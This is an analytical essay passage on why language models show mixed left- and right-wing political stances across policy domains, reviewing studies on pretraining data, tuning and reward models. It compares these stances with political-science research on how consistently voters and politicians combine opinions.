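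Measurement error could also produce a match, because both the stance classifier and the people who coded the questionnaire did worst on law and order. If a share e of the documents end up on the wrong side, the measured stance is

measured stance = true stance × (1 − 2e).

If one document in five is coded on the wrong side, a true stance of −0.5 shrinks to −0.3. Coding errors in the questionnaire would shrink the models' scores in the same way. In a domain that is hard to code, the text and the models would therefore both score closer to zero, whether or not one influenced the other.

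The training text is an even poorer explanation for the 2024 finding that larger models supported law and order, because nothing in the six datasets points towards support for stricter policing. It is also a poor explanation for the moderate support for a liberal economy in that study, since all six datasets have more documents against a liberal economy than for one. However, the models in that study learned from different data, most of which their developers haven't released, and that data may have had a different balance.

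### Base models and their tuned versions

Aldahoul and colleagues tested the other possible cause by giving their American survey questions to three base models (Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and to the tuned version of each. On their scale for the 2022 survey, the average strong Democrat scores about −3 and the average strong Republican about +4.

On the 2022 questions, the base versions of Qwen and Falcon scored near the centre, while Llama's scored −1.73. After tuning, all three models scored about −2.75, a shift to the left of 3.4 points for Qwen, 2.9 for Falcon and 1.0 for Llama. The 2024 questions gave similar results. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the models' partisan lean comes mainly from tuning rather than from the text they were first trained on.

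They add that tuning makes a model's positions more coherent, because the variance of its answers fell from at or above the median voter's level to that of strong partisans. But this variance only reflects how one-sided the answers are overall, so the drop is the same leftward shift measured differently. The comparison covers only overall positions, so it can't show which domains tuning affected most.

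A base model could also land near the centre because it favours one answer regardless of the policy. Mistral's Nemo always chose whichever of "support" and "oppose" came first, so Aldahoul and colleagues dropped it. The other three base models gave largely the same answers in both orders, which rules out a strong preference for the first option but not a preference for the word "support".

The pattern seems different in OLMo 3, whose base model already takes the same side as the tuned versions in each domain, only more weakly. The base model's stance is not statistically significant in two of the eight domains. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues therefore argue that the link between text and stance exists before tuning starts.

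The two results are compatible if the text gives a model a slight lean and tuning strengthens it. A slight left lean in most domains would produce small scores with the expected signs in one study and a position near the centre in the other. OLMo 3's tuning data could well strengthen such a lean, because about 86 per cent of its slanted example answers lean left, compared with 64 per cent of the slanted documents in Dolma 3. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies used different models and questions.

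Moore and colleagues seem to contradict both studies, since they found base models more consistent than tuned ones, but the disagreement comes from how consistency is measured. A base model might give the left-wing answer with a probability of 55 per cent on five questions and 45 per cent on five others. Moore and colleagues would call it very consistent, because its probabilities barely change from question to question. Aldahoul and colleagues record only the more likely answer to each question, so they would see a five-to-five split and call the model as inconsistent as possible.

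Now suppose tuning makes the model almost certain of a left-wing answer on eight questions and of a right-wing answer on the other two. The variance falls from 1 to 0.64, which looks like an improvement, but the measure based on probabilities gets worse because the two right-wing answers are now far from the other eight. Both measures are correct, since the model's answers have gone from weak leanings to near certainty, mostly on the left.

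### Can tuning set the direction as well?

In controlled experiments, tuning does more than strengthen an existing lean. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tuned three base models on answers to American survey questions. They chose questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently, and varied one group's share of the training answers from 0 to 100 per cent.

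The models followed whichever group had the larger share of the training data, and they exaggerated its majority when they answered directly. Their answers also shifted, though less, on questions the training hadn't covered. When the models reasoned before answering, the exaggeration mostly disappeared, but they still favoured the majority.

This suggests that tuning might create differences between domains by exaggerating imbalances in the example answers. A model would then end up near the extreme on subjects with very one-sided examples and stay in the middle on subjects with an even mix. In the published counts for OLMo's example answers, 304 documents support environmental protection and nine oppose it, while 51 support law and order and 115 oppose it.

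But OLMo 3 doesn't clearly oppose law and order, although by this logic it should, since 115 against 51 is still a clear majority. One reason may be that Liu and colleagues trained their models only on opinions, whereas slanted documents make up less than 3 per cent of OLMo's tuning data.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used ordinary tuning data instead. They tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on either WildChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots, or Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, and tracked the models' answers to 550 questions on 11 topics. On immigration, tuning the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Tuning it on Alpaca left that share almost unchanged but raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points. The same base model can therefore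 end up neutral or in favour of immigration depending on which data it is tuned on, even though that choice probably had nothing to do with immigration.

Bhatia and colleagues found that the next stage, training on preferred and rejected answers, changed these positions little. They attribute this to the two answers in each pair expressing values that were too similar. But one training method raised support by 27 points on climate change, 18 on immigration and 11 on abortion. These shifts came from the same model and the same training data, so a single round of tuning can move a model's position more than twice as far on some subjects as on others.

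### Rewards that differ by topic

Some developers use human preferences to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, and then tune the assistant to earn high scores. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) gave reward models 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topics. The three publicly available reward models they tested all scored the left-wing statements higher on average. So did most of the reward models the researchers had trained only to prefer true statements to false ones, even though that training data contained almost no politics.

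They also estimated the difference by topic. Their table gives an overall effect and an adjustment for each topic, and adding the two gives the difference for that topic. In the sums below, a negative number means the left-wing statement scored higher.

| Topic | Reward models trained on human preferences | Reward models trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Gun control | −0.72 | −0.05 |
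| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Tuning an assistant with the first group of reward models would push it strongly to the left on climate change and hardly at all on taxes. In the American survey, most of the newer models were similarly to the left of strong Democrats on climate but not on taxes. Of all the evidence on causes, the reward-model evidence comes closest to explaining why the lean differs between domains, but these reward models are small and old, and nobody has shown that today's assistants learned from similar ones.

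It doesn't explain support for law and order. Fulay and colleagues name the death penalty as a topic where the left-wing lean is weak or reversed. But once the overall effect is added, this is true only of the reward models trained on facts, while those trained on human preferences still favour the left-wing side.

### Changing one domain and checking the others

Experiments suggest that a model's stances in different domains are linked, which makes it harder to explain how a model could become left-wing on welfare and right-wing on crime. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on 1,000 slanted answers about one of six topics, including crime and guns, immigration, and the economy. They filtered out training questions that also touched on another topic. In most cases, the models' answers on the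 other five topics still moved in the same political direction. As few as 100 examples were enough to cause this.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested the same idea with a newer model and much less obvious material. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, academic answers that leaned right, leaned left or were balanced. They then asked the tuned models about other subjects and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The table shows the change on criminal justice, which was not in the training data.

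| Economics answers used for tuning | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | −0.32 | −0.11 |
| Left-leaning | +0.20 | +0.13 |
| Balanced | −0.11 | −0.10 |

Of the ten subjects tested, answers on criminal justice moved furthest after right-leaning training. A test without a judge gave the same result. In that test, GPT-4.1 chose the left-wing option in 26 per cent of its answers on criminal justice after right-leaning training, and in all of them after left-leaning training.

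The slant of the answers can't be the whole explanation, though, because the balanced answers moved Gemma's stance on criminal justice almost as far right as the right-leaning ones did. Rewriting the right-leaning answers in the usual chatbot style cut the shift in GPT-4.1 from −0.32 to −0.11, so tone matters too.

Cultural cues also don't always bring a set of political views with them. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two versions of a Qwen model, one tuned to prefer coastal American teams and the other southern ones. Their answers to nine political questions changed, but not in the expected liberal and conservative directions, and the two versions gave similar answers to most of the questions.

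Still, the experiments with political and economic material make the 2024 profile harder to explain. If tuning pushes a model to the left on welfare, its answers on crime should tend to move left too. If they move less, the model could end up less left-wing on crime than on welfare, as most newer models are. Explaining support for stricter policing would take something that pushes the model to the right on crime, or a questionnaire that makes the support look stronger than it is.

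### Training for harmlessness

Harmlessness training, in which developers teach assistants to avoid contributing to harm, is one possible cause. A model might generalise from this to favouring any policy that promises protection. That would include pollution limits and social insurance, which count as left-wing, but also more police and more surveillance cameras, which count as right-wing. The explanation is appealing because a single cause would account for both the left-wing and the right-wing stances.

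None of the experiments above tests this idea directly. Fulay and colleagues point out that preference data is often meant to promote helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness at once, so it is hard to tell which one causes a political shift. Their gun control results fit the idea, but they fit an ordinary left-wing lean equally well.

The indirect evidence from OLMo 3 gives this explanation little support. Its tuning data includes clusters of documents in which "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respectful" are typical words, so the model has probably had some training of this sort. The words suggest that much of it concerns discrimination, and such training would be more likely to affect answers about a liberal society than answers about the police. The tuned model also has almost no stance on law and order.

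The 2024 result may not need this explanation, because the prompts' wording about benefit and harm could have favoured safety measures however the models were trained.

The idea is too flexible. Facial recognition in public places might prevent crime, but it might also harm people through surveillance or mistaken arrests, so a model trained to avoid harm could support or oppose it. A proper test would tune the same base model twice, with and without the harmlessness examples, and keep everything else the same. The questions would have to include measures that give the police more power and measures that protect people from the police, and the researchers would have to state in advance which of these a harmless model should support.

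## How consistent human political views are

Many voters hold left-wing views on some subjects and right-wing views on others, so a model that favours both a larger welfare state and tougher policing looks less inconsistent compared with voters than with most party programmes. Political scientists have studied how people combine their opinions since at least the 1960s, and their results provide a standard for judging a model's mixed positions.

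### Constraint

The central idea is "constraint", a word Converse (1964) used in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* for how well an observer who knows one of a person's opinions can predict the others. In his example, an observer who learns that an American opposes expanding Social Security would guess that this person is a conservative who also opposes nationalising private industries, federal aid to education and steeply progressive income taxes.

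Researchers measure constraint as a correlation across many people, so a single respondent has no constraint score. For one respondent, researchers can only check whether that person's combination of views is common.

Logic explains little of the consistency between people's political views. A government can't raise spending, cut taxes and improve its budget balance at the same time, yet Converse reports that the Americans who wanted more welfare services also tended to be the most insistent on tax cuts. He thought that most consistency has social origins. In his account, a very small number of people work out which positions belong together, and everyone else learns those positions as a package, often without the reasons for combining them.

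These packages can look arbitrary to outsiders. The Shakers, like the Amish, were a religious community that had withdrawn from the world, but they prized technology and built a prototype of the washing machine, which surprised visitors who expected them to reject technology as the Amish did. When Converse was writing, the American temperance movement seemed a natural ally of the small-town Republican right, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left. If Converse is right, party programmes usually combine support for welfare with suspicion of the police largely for historical reasons.

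Converse compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a sample of the national electorate. Both groups answered similar questions on four domestic and three foreign issues. The table shows the average strength of the correlations, ignoring their direction.

| Correlation between | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
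| A domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The public's opinions on different domestic issues were less closely correlated with each other than the candidates' opinions on domestic issues were with their opinions on foreign policy. Some correlations also had opposite signs in the two groups. Candidates who favoured federal aid to education tended to favour an active foreign policy (a correlation of 0.35), while among the public the correlation was −0.17. Using the candidates' pattern to predict the public's views on these two issues would therefore have been less accurate than assuming the views were unrelated.

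People also show a gap like the one between models' answers to questionnaires and their votes on real proposals. Converse cites research by Prothro and Grigg in which Americans widely supported general principles of freedom and tolerance, but supported them much less when asked about specific cases. He thought people sincerely held both opinions and didn't see that the case fell under the principle.

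### Are voters inconsistent, or are the questions poor?

Weak correlations can also come from poor measurement. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, therefore used several questions per issue instead of one. As Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2018) summarise the argument, averaging the answers reduces measurement error and shows that stable opinions are widespread, at least within broad issue domains.

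The effect can be large. Let s be the share of the variation in answers to one question that reflects a real opinion and not chance. For the average of k similar questions, that share rises to

ks / (1 + (k − 1)s).

If both issues are measured equally well, the observed correlation between them is the true correlation multiplied by this share. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5 and s is 0.4. The observed correlation is then only 0.20 with one question per issue, 0.38 with five, and 0.43 with ten.

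Noise therefore probably explains some of the weak constraint that Converse found among the public. But for noise to explain the whole gap between candidates and the public on domestic issues, the candidates' answers would have to contain more than twice as much real opinion as the public's, which is possible but seems unlikely.

But averaging hides real differences among a voter's answers, just as it does among a model's. For example, a voter who wants fewer asylum seekers but easier naturalisation gets a stable, moderate score on migration.

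Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, took a different route. They used a survey that asked Americans the same 13 policy questions in January and again in February 2014. Of the 1,137 people in the first round, 513 also took part in the second. The researchers treated each answer as the sum of three parts:

answer = ideology + idiosyncrasy + instability.

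On average, people's positions on a single left-right scale (ideology) accounted for 14 per cent of the variation. Views that didn't fit those positions but were still there in the second round (idiosyncrasy) accounted for 42 per cent, and views that changed between rounds (instability) accounted for 45 per cent.

Ideology accounts for 14 / (14 + 42), or 25 per cent, of the stable part. So Ansolabehere and colleagues have a point that the public holds real opinions, but most of those opinions don't follow from a person's position on the left-right scale. Views on immigration were the most idiosyncratic. They were stable, but people's other views hardly predicted them. The issues did not include policing.

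Politicians again look very different from citizens. In a comparison using one round of answers, ideology accounted for 55 per cent of the variation among state legislators and 15 per cent among citizens. The figure was 23 per cent among citizens who knew more about politics and 12 per cent among those who knew less.

Politicians' views may be consistent partly because of pressure from others. Coppock and Green (2022) looked for what Converse called dynamic constraint, where a change of mind on one issue forces a change on another, and found that even elites lack it. Their experiment suggests that people may be more likely to criticize elites for inconsistent positions. Such criticism would keep politicians' views consistent without any deeper connection between them.

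Freeze and Montgomery (2015) argue in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* that others have overstated how unstable and incoherent public opinion is. Enke (2020) reports that policy views correlate across domains in a "strikingly similar fashion" throughout the Western world. He explains this partly by differences in how much people's altruism and trust shrink with social distance. But correlations can follow the same pattern in many countries and still be weak, so his result is compatible with the low figures for ideology.

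### Three kinds of moderate

A voter near the middle of the left-right scale may

- have no real opinions and answer more or less at random,
- hold centrist opinions on most issues, or
- hold strong left-wing and right-wing opinions that cancel out.

Aldahoul and colleagues apply this distinction to language models. They conclude that models look moderate overall because their strongly partisan positions on different topics offset one another, "much like moderate voters". It is disputed whether moderate voters are like this.

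*Moderates* (Fowler, Hill and colleagues, 2022) argues that most moderate voters are real centrists. A single yes/no question can't show this, because a centrist may oppose both raising the minimum wage to $20, which is a conservative answer, and cutting it to $5, which is a liberal one. The pattern across several questions is more informative. Suppose three questions are ordered so that a voter who fits the left-right scale and gives the conservative answer to one also gives it to all the later ones. Such a voter can answer in only four of the eight possible ways, and a centrist switches from liberal to conservative answers somewhere along the list. A voter who is conservative on the first question and liberal on the other two doesn't fit the scale.

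Real answers are messier, so Fowler and colleagues used a statistical model that sorts respondents into three types by how probable their answers are under each type.

| Type | Probability of a conservative answer to question j |
|---|---|
| Downsian (fits the left-right scale) | 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j(θ − b_j))), where θ is the person's position |
| Conversian (real views that don't fit the scale) | λ_j, the same for everyone of this type |
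| Inattentive | ½ |

The Downsian formula is the two-parameter item response model, in which b_j is the question's location and a_j is its discrimination. Fowler and colleagues classify about 73 per cent of respondents as Downsian and call the middle third of that group moderates, who hold centrist views on most issues.

They checked this against two questions from a 2010 survey, one on abolishing the minimum wage and one on raising it to $15. As expected, moderates were the most likely to reject both. Conversians supported the increase even more often than liberal Downsians did. The inattentive were about equally likely to give any of the four combinations of answers, but this result is based on ten people.

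Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a critique also titled *Moderates*, call the main finding "a feature of geometry, not politics". Downsians can fall anywhere along a line, so the type can describe many patterns of answers, while all Conversians share one set of probabilities, which amounts to a single point. Voters with unusual views who aren't close to that point are therefore usually classified as Downsians.

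Suppose a survey has ten questions on the economy and ten on security, each of which splits the public evenly. The model has fitted its Conversian type to libertarians, who give the right-wing answer on the economy and the left-wing answer on security 90 per cent of the time. A voter with the opposite views gives nine left-wing answers on the economy and nine right-wing ones on security. The probability of those 20 answers is 0.1¹⁸ × 0.9², or about 10⁻¹⁸, for a Conversian and 0.5²⁰, or about 10⁻⁶, for a Downsian exactly in the centre. The inattentive type fits as well as the centrist does, but if the model's estimate of the share of inattentive people is low, it will label this voter a moderate, even though the voter has no centrist views.

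Simulations produced the same kind of error. Broockman and Lauderdale invented 5,000 voters whose views in each of 15 policy domains were unrelated to their views in the others, and mixed them with 10,000 more ideological voters. The model classed three-quarters of the non-ideological voters as Downsian. In another test, they created data with the same correlations between questions as the real surveys but only one type of voter. The model still estimated about the same share of Downsians as before.

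That last test is hard to rebut, and the 73 per cent figure fails it. This doesn't show that centrists are rare, a claim for which Broockman and Lauderdale rely on earlier research by Broockman. In that research, only 18 per cent of voters supported a policy between the two parties' positions on a typical issue, and people with mixed views were no more likely to support such a policy than consistent liberals or conservatives. To settle the matter, Broockman and Lauderdale recommend asking about a range of policies on each issue and repeating the questions later. The minimum-wage check by Fowler and colleagues partly does the first of these, and it shows that some voters in the middle hold a middle position, though only on one issue.

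In a more recent American survey, Blue Rose Research asked thousands of people to describe their ideal party and had a language model group the answers, according to Strength In Numbers (2026). Most self-described moderates ended up in left-wing, right-wing, anti-system or affordability-focused groups rather than centrist ones. This result depends on how well the model sorted the answers, but it fits the view that many moderates want quite different things.

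### Left on the economy, right on culture

Political scientists who study Western Europe call people left-authoritarian if they are left-wing on economics and favour order and tradition on cultural questions. This combination is especially relevant to models that support both welfare and strict policing.

Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2019), in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, tested how cultural and economic views are related in 99 countries. They found few countries with the familiar left-right pattern, in which people with right-wing cultural views also tend to have right-wing economic views. More often, cultural conservatives were further left on economics than other people in their country.

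A wish for security may explain this. Malka and Soto (2015) argue that it naturally draws people to cultural conservatism, while its effect on their economic views depends on influences that can conflict. A person who wants security might well want the state to protect them from poverty, but might also hear from conservative politicians that free markets and traditional values belong together.

A correlation doesn't give the number of left-authoritarian voters, but it does allow an estimate. If both sets of views follow a bell curve and r is the correlation between right-wing positions on the two, the share of people who are left of the median on economics and right of it on culture is

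arccos(r) / 2π.

| Correlation | Left on economics, right on culture |
|---|---|
| −0.20 | 28% |
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.21 | 22% |
| 0.36 | 19% |
| 0.60 | 15% |

The combination is therefore common even where the two sets of views are clearly correlated. These shares include people close to the median, so far fewer would hold both views strongly. Cultural conservatism also covers subjects such as religion and family life, so the table doesn't show exactly how many people want both generous welfare and strict policing.

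The American surveys include such people too. In the study by Fowler and colleagues, the Conversians gave liberal answers on the minimum wage and conservative ones on abortion. The researchers suggest that many of them may be liberal on economic policy and conservative on social policy.

### What people write to chatbots

The two positive correlations in the middle of the table come from conversations with chatbots. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) analysed users' messages in 4.3 million conversations from three public collections. Only 3.9 per cent of the conversations had any political content, and most of those were requests for information or help with a text. Users expressed their own position in 8.2 per cent of the political conversations in WildChat, 10.6 per cent in LMSYS-Chat and 27.8 per cent in ShareChat, which consists of conversations that people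 chose to share.

GPT-4.1 mini rated these positions separately for economic and social views, from −2 (strongly left) to +2 (strongly right). The two ratings correlated at 0.21 in WildChat, 0.27 in ShareChat and 0.36 in LMSYS-Chat. In all three collections, users leaned slightly left on economics and slightly right on social questions, as in the left-authoritarian combination.

Errors in the ratings probably make the link between economic and social views look weaker than it is. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also rated the messages, and its economic scores correlated with GPT-4.1 mini's at 0.71. If the social scores are about as accurate, dividing by 0.71 raises the range of correlations to between 0.30 and 0.51. The link could also look stronger than it is, because the same model rated both kinds of view from the same messages, and signs that a user was generally left-wing or right-wing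 could have influenced both ratings.

The users aren't a sample of any electorate, and they come from many countries, where the two sets of views may be linked differently. Some may have been writing for an assignment rather than expressing their own views. The study is still a useful check on the surveys because the users weren't answering a questionnaire, and their views didn't follow a single left-right divide either.

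### Why few parties offer the combination

With two possible stances in each of Smartvote's eight policy domains, there are 2⁸, or 256, possible combinations. No parliament has that many parties, so most combinations don't match any party's programme.

That doesn't explain why the left-authoritarian combination in particular is missing, but Converse's account suggests a reason. The people who write party programmes belong to the small group that creates the packages of views or knows them best, and among politicians left-wing economic views usually come with left-wing views on other subjects. The experiment by Coppock and Green suggests that colleagues may criticise a candidate who breaks this pattern for being inconsistent.

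Voters with mixed views also don't form a bloc that a new party could easily win over. Broockman and Lauderdale note that most studies find these voters very varied. Two left-authoritarian voters could agree on pensions and prison sentences but disagree about immigration, climate policy and the army. Each then has to decide which half of their views to vote on, and the election result doesn't reflect the other half.

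### Two different tests

Whether a model's positions match a party programme is therefore a different question from whether they would be normal for a person. Published claims about models use both standards, and it is often unclear which one applies.

| Claim | Comparison | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models have no worldview that leans one way across issues (Ceron and colleagues) | A consistent left or right leaning | Party programme |
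| Models are left of the average Swiss parliamentarian (Barmettler) | Politicians, along the lines that divide them | Party programme |
| Models agree most with left-wing parties (*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*) | Parties' votes | Party programme |
| Models' inconsistency closely mirrors that of real voters (Aldahoul and colleagues) | American voters | Normal for a person |

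Ceron and colleagues did not compare the models' stances across policy domains with those of voters. Their six students answered questions that tested whether people keep their stance when the wording changes, not whether they take the same side on welfare and crime. The finding that larger models lack a consistent leaning is correct when they are judged against party programmes, but most voters would also lack one by that standard.

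Aldahoul and colleagues chose the right people for their comparison, but the variance of the answers can't show which positions people tend to hold together. A proper test would count how many voters share the model's whole combination of stances across domains.

Comparing a model with party programmes and comparing it with voters can give opposite results. A model that gave the left-wing answer to every question would match a left-wing programme very well, but few voters are that consistent. A model that is left-wing on welfare and right-wing on policing fits few programmes but may resemble a fifth of the electorate or more. The result also depends on the country. Economic and cultural views are positively correlated in some countries and negatively in others, so a profile that is common in one country can be unusual in another.

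## Does a mixed profile rule out a coherent political outlook?

A combination of left-wing and right-wing positions can be common among voters without hanging together. Ceron and colleagues denied the larger models a worldview across policy issues because their positions were mixed. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. In a coherent political outlook, shared principles support the positions.
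2. The usual left-wing and right-wing bundles of positions follow such principles.
3. The model reliably takes left-wing positions in some policy domains and right-wing ones in others.
4. Therefore, the model has no coherent political outlook.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because even if the left-wing and right-wing bundles each rest on their own set of principles, a different principle could support a mixture. Libertarians, for instance, usually want both lower taxes and fewer police powers. In *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, Joshi names libertarians and Marxists as people whose views might plausibly derive from a core principle. The argument works only if no other bundle rests on shared principles, which is much harder to defend.

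### From principles to positions

It seems reasonable to expect a political outlook to rest on principles, but a principle rarely settles a policy question without some facts. Joshi's example is the Priority View, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. One person who accepts it may support a higher minimum wage because it raises low incomes, while another may oppose the increase because they think it would put unskilled workers out of work. They disagree about economics, and their answers alone wouldn't show that they share a principle.

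Likewise, whether concern for the worst-off supports more police depends on how much crime the extra officers would prevent in poor neighbourhoods and how they would treat residents.

A coherent outlook can also rest on several principles. A person who values both security and privacy, for example, might accept cameras at railway stations but reject online tracking. Hardly anyone's outlook would count as coherent if it had to follow from a single principle.

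If a political outlook can rest on several principles, anyone can invent enough of them to fit any set of answers. Weatherall and O'Connor (2020), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, point out that one could define an ideology as believing exactly what a certain group believes, but that this would explain nothing. A principle is informative only if it rules out some answers and predicts others that were not used to formulate it.

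### Are left and right natural bundles?

Hyrum and Verlan Lewis, in *The Myth of Left and Right* (2022), reject the idea that left and right follow principles at all. Lewis (2020) sets out the main argument in *Our Big Fight Over Nothing*. The "essentialist" theory holds that one underlying issue, such as equality or change, ties the positions on each side together. The Lewises instead defend the "social" theory, which resembles Converse's idea that people learn their positions as a package, but adds that people join a political tribe first and only later find a principle that seems to connect its positions.

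As evidence, Lewis cites research by Weeden and Kurzban showing that people's views don't fit the usual bundles until they have learned to think in terms of left and right. He also points to positions that changed quickly. Within about a decade, he writes, self-described American conservatives went from strongly supporting free trade to strongly opposing it, and from favouring military intervention abroad to isolationism.

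The proposed principles also fit some issues poorly. In *The Rational Partisan*, Hedden considers the idea that the left believes in big government and the right in small government. Yet the right usually supports banning abortion, which is a large government intrusion into private life. Police, prisons and armies are also part of government, so a model that supports both more welfare and more policing is more consistent about the size of the state than either of the usual bundles of positions. However, support for big government can't be the principle behind the 2024 profile, because the same models also moderately supported deregulation and spending cuts.

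The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the brothers go too far. In *Semi-Intellectual*, he replies that knowledge of addition and knowledge of multiplication don't correlate among first-graders either, which doesn't show that arithmetic is a social convention. People who learn about politics may be absorbing a package of views, but they may also be starting to see real connections between issues. Caplan prefers a mixed theory in which left and right, like Christianity, have a large social component and some intellectual content.

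Verlan Lewis answers that fitting some observations doesn't make a false theory 15 per cent true, just as it isn't 15 per cent true that the sun revolves around the earth. Caplan is more convincing here, because evidence that social influence is strong doesn't show that it explains everything. But his modest claim doesn't support the argument against mixed profiles, which needs principles strong enough to make any departure from the bundles incoherent.

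Political opinions that tend to go together are also not very strongly correlated. Joshi cites a survey of 406 Americans in which support for a higher minimum wage correlated at 0.44 with the view that the police unfairly target African Americans. That is high for opinions on such different subjects, but the square of 0.44 is 0.19, so either answer accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

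### Is it suspicious to agree with one side on everything?

Some philosophers think people who always agree with one side have more to explain than people with mixed views. Michael Huemer, whom Hedden quotes, suggests that some people may be good at finding the truth, in which case their answers to unrelated questions would cluster around the correct answers. People who are bad at it should give scattered answers rather than cluster around the opposite ones. Since American politics has two opposing clusters, Huemer concludes that neither is likely to be the true one.

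Joshi illustrates this with the example of a physics exam made up of two-option questions. Physicists would mostly agree on the right answers, while everyone else would guess and get about half right. Partisans who think their side is right on every disputed issue must believe that their opponents do much worse than guessing. Joshi doubts that any realistic way of forming beliefs would make people so consistently wrong about unrelated subjects.

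This objection doesn't apply to people with mixed views, but that doesn't make them rational. Joshi imagines a man called Bill who chooses his political views by reading tea leaves and ends up with five liberal and four conservative positions. A language model's mixed profile could, in principle, be just as arbitrary.

Hedden defends the partisans with a simple probability model. Suppose many people think independently about ten unrelated yes/no questions, and each person has a 60 per cent chance of getting any one right. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The chance of giving one particular set of answers with five right and five wrong is 0.6⁵ × 0.4⁵, or about 0.08 per cent. The fully correct set is therefore the most common among independent thinkers, though other clusters can form when people copy an opinion leader. On this model, learning that you belong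 to a cluster should make you more confident that you are right about everything.

This is a good answer to Huemer and Joshi if people think independently and do better than chance. But it gives no reason to distrust mixed views. In Hedden's example, more than 99 per cent of the independent thinkers get at least one question wrong, and the average one gets four wrong. Even if one party were right about everything, most people who think for themselves would disagree with it on several issues.

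Another defence of the bundles appeals to shared values. Weatherall and O'Connor describe the linguist George Lakoff's theory that American conservatives see government as a strict father and progressives see it as a nurturing parent. Joshi considers Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory the most promising reply to his own argument. According to Haidt, liberals respond mainly to care and fairness, while conservatives give loyalty, authority and sanctity about as much weight as care and fairness. Joshi objects that Haidt's questionnaire may favour conservative examples of sacred values, such as chastity, and overlook what liberals treat as sacred.

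Even if Haidt is right, his theory allows for supporting both welfare and strict policing, because someone who cares strongly about both suffering and authority has a reason to support each.

Trust can also produce the bundles. In *Interthematic Polarization*, Dellsén imagines that you disagree with someone about one subject and then hear their opinion on an unrelated one. You think they were wrong the first time because they reasoned badly or had misleading evidence. Either problem may well affect their other opinions, so it makes sense to trust them a little less than someone who agreed with you. If everyone reasons this way, opinions on unrelated subjects become correlated.

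Weatherall and O'Connor show a similar process in a simulation. Each simulated person repeatedly chooses between an option that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds slightly more often, though people are uncertain of its success rate. Everyone shares their results, but people give less weight to results from those whose beliefs differ from their own. When the simulation includes several unrelated problems and people judge each other's trustworthiness by beliefs about all of them, factions with correlated beliefs form. The simulation contains no ideology, party or shared interest. Weatherall and O'Connor conclude that bundles of beliefs can arise this way, not that all of them do.

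These accounts of trust help explain how a reasonable person could hold all of a party's views. But they also weaken the argument against mixed profiles, because they explain why people hold those views together without relying on a principle that connects them.

The remaining premise, that the model has a mixed profile, is doubtful for most newer models. Even the 2024 result for law and order is based on few statements, most of which propose tougher measures. What such a result means also depends on why positions are grouped as "left" or "right", which is disputed. If the labels partly reflect historical alliances, a right-wing stance on policing shows which parties a model agrees with on that subject, but it doesn't by itself contradict the model's stance on welfare.

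### One-sided answers without an outlook

A model that takes the left-wing side in every domain may still lack a coherent political outlook. If many writers in its training text support welfare and distrust the police, the model can learn both opinions without learning any connection between them. It could likewise learn that American liberals like lattes, an association that can arise without any deep ideological cause, according to research cited by Weatherall and O'Connor.

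Three imaginary models show the difference:

- **The protector** supports higher benefits and stricter policing, and gives the same reason for both: the state should protect vulnerable people from poverty and from crime.
- **The reciter** gives the answers in a left-wing party's programme on every subject.
- **The switcher** supports strict policing in one language and opposes it in another, much as some models' votes on Swiss referendums changed with the language.

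A model that recites a party's positions looks the most coherent on a left-right scale. To find out whether it is, researchers need tests that don't depend on party labels.

**Stability.** The stance should be reliable and stay the same when the question is translated. Moore and colleagues assume that having a value requires consistency, and they expect a person fluent in several languages to answer a question the same way in each. The protector and the reciter can pass this test, but the switcher fails it. Researchers should name the country in each question, because "our police" could reasonably refer to different forces in German and in Japanese.

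If a model's stated reason for supporting both welfare and firm policing is that they protect vulnerable people, that reason should also apply to cases the model hasn't yet discussed. Limits on police use of force against mentally ill people would be a good test, since they protect a vulnerable group but restrict the police. If the model opposes such limits, its stated reason probably doesn't explain its answers. Its support for a crime measure should also fall if researchers tell it that the measure wouldn't reduce crime.

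Researchers could test whether a model is reciting party positions by presenting the same proposal under different party labels and checking whether its answers change with the label. Joshi cites an experiment by Cohen (2003) in which people's attitudes to a social policy depended almost entirely on the position their party had supposedly taken.

A coherent political outlook should give some guidance on trade-offs between goals, such as when a city can afford either more police officers or more social workers. A model's answers should also be consistent with each other. If it accepts surveillance cameras that prevent ten assaults a year, it should also accept them when they prevent twenty, all else being equal.

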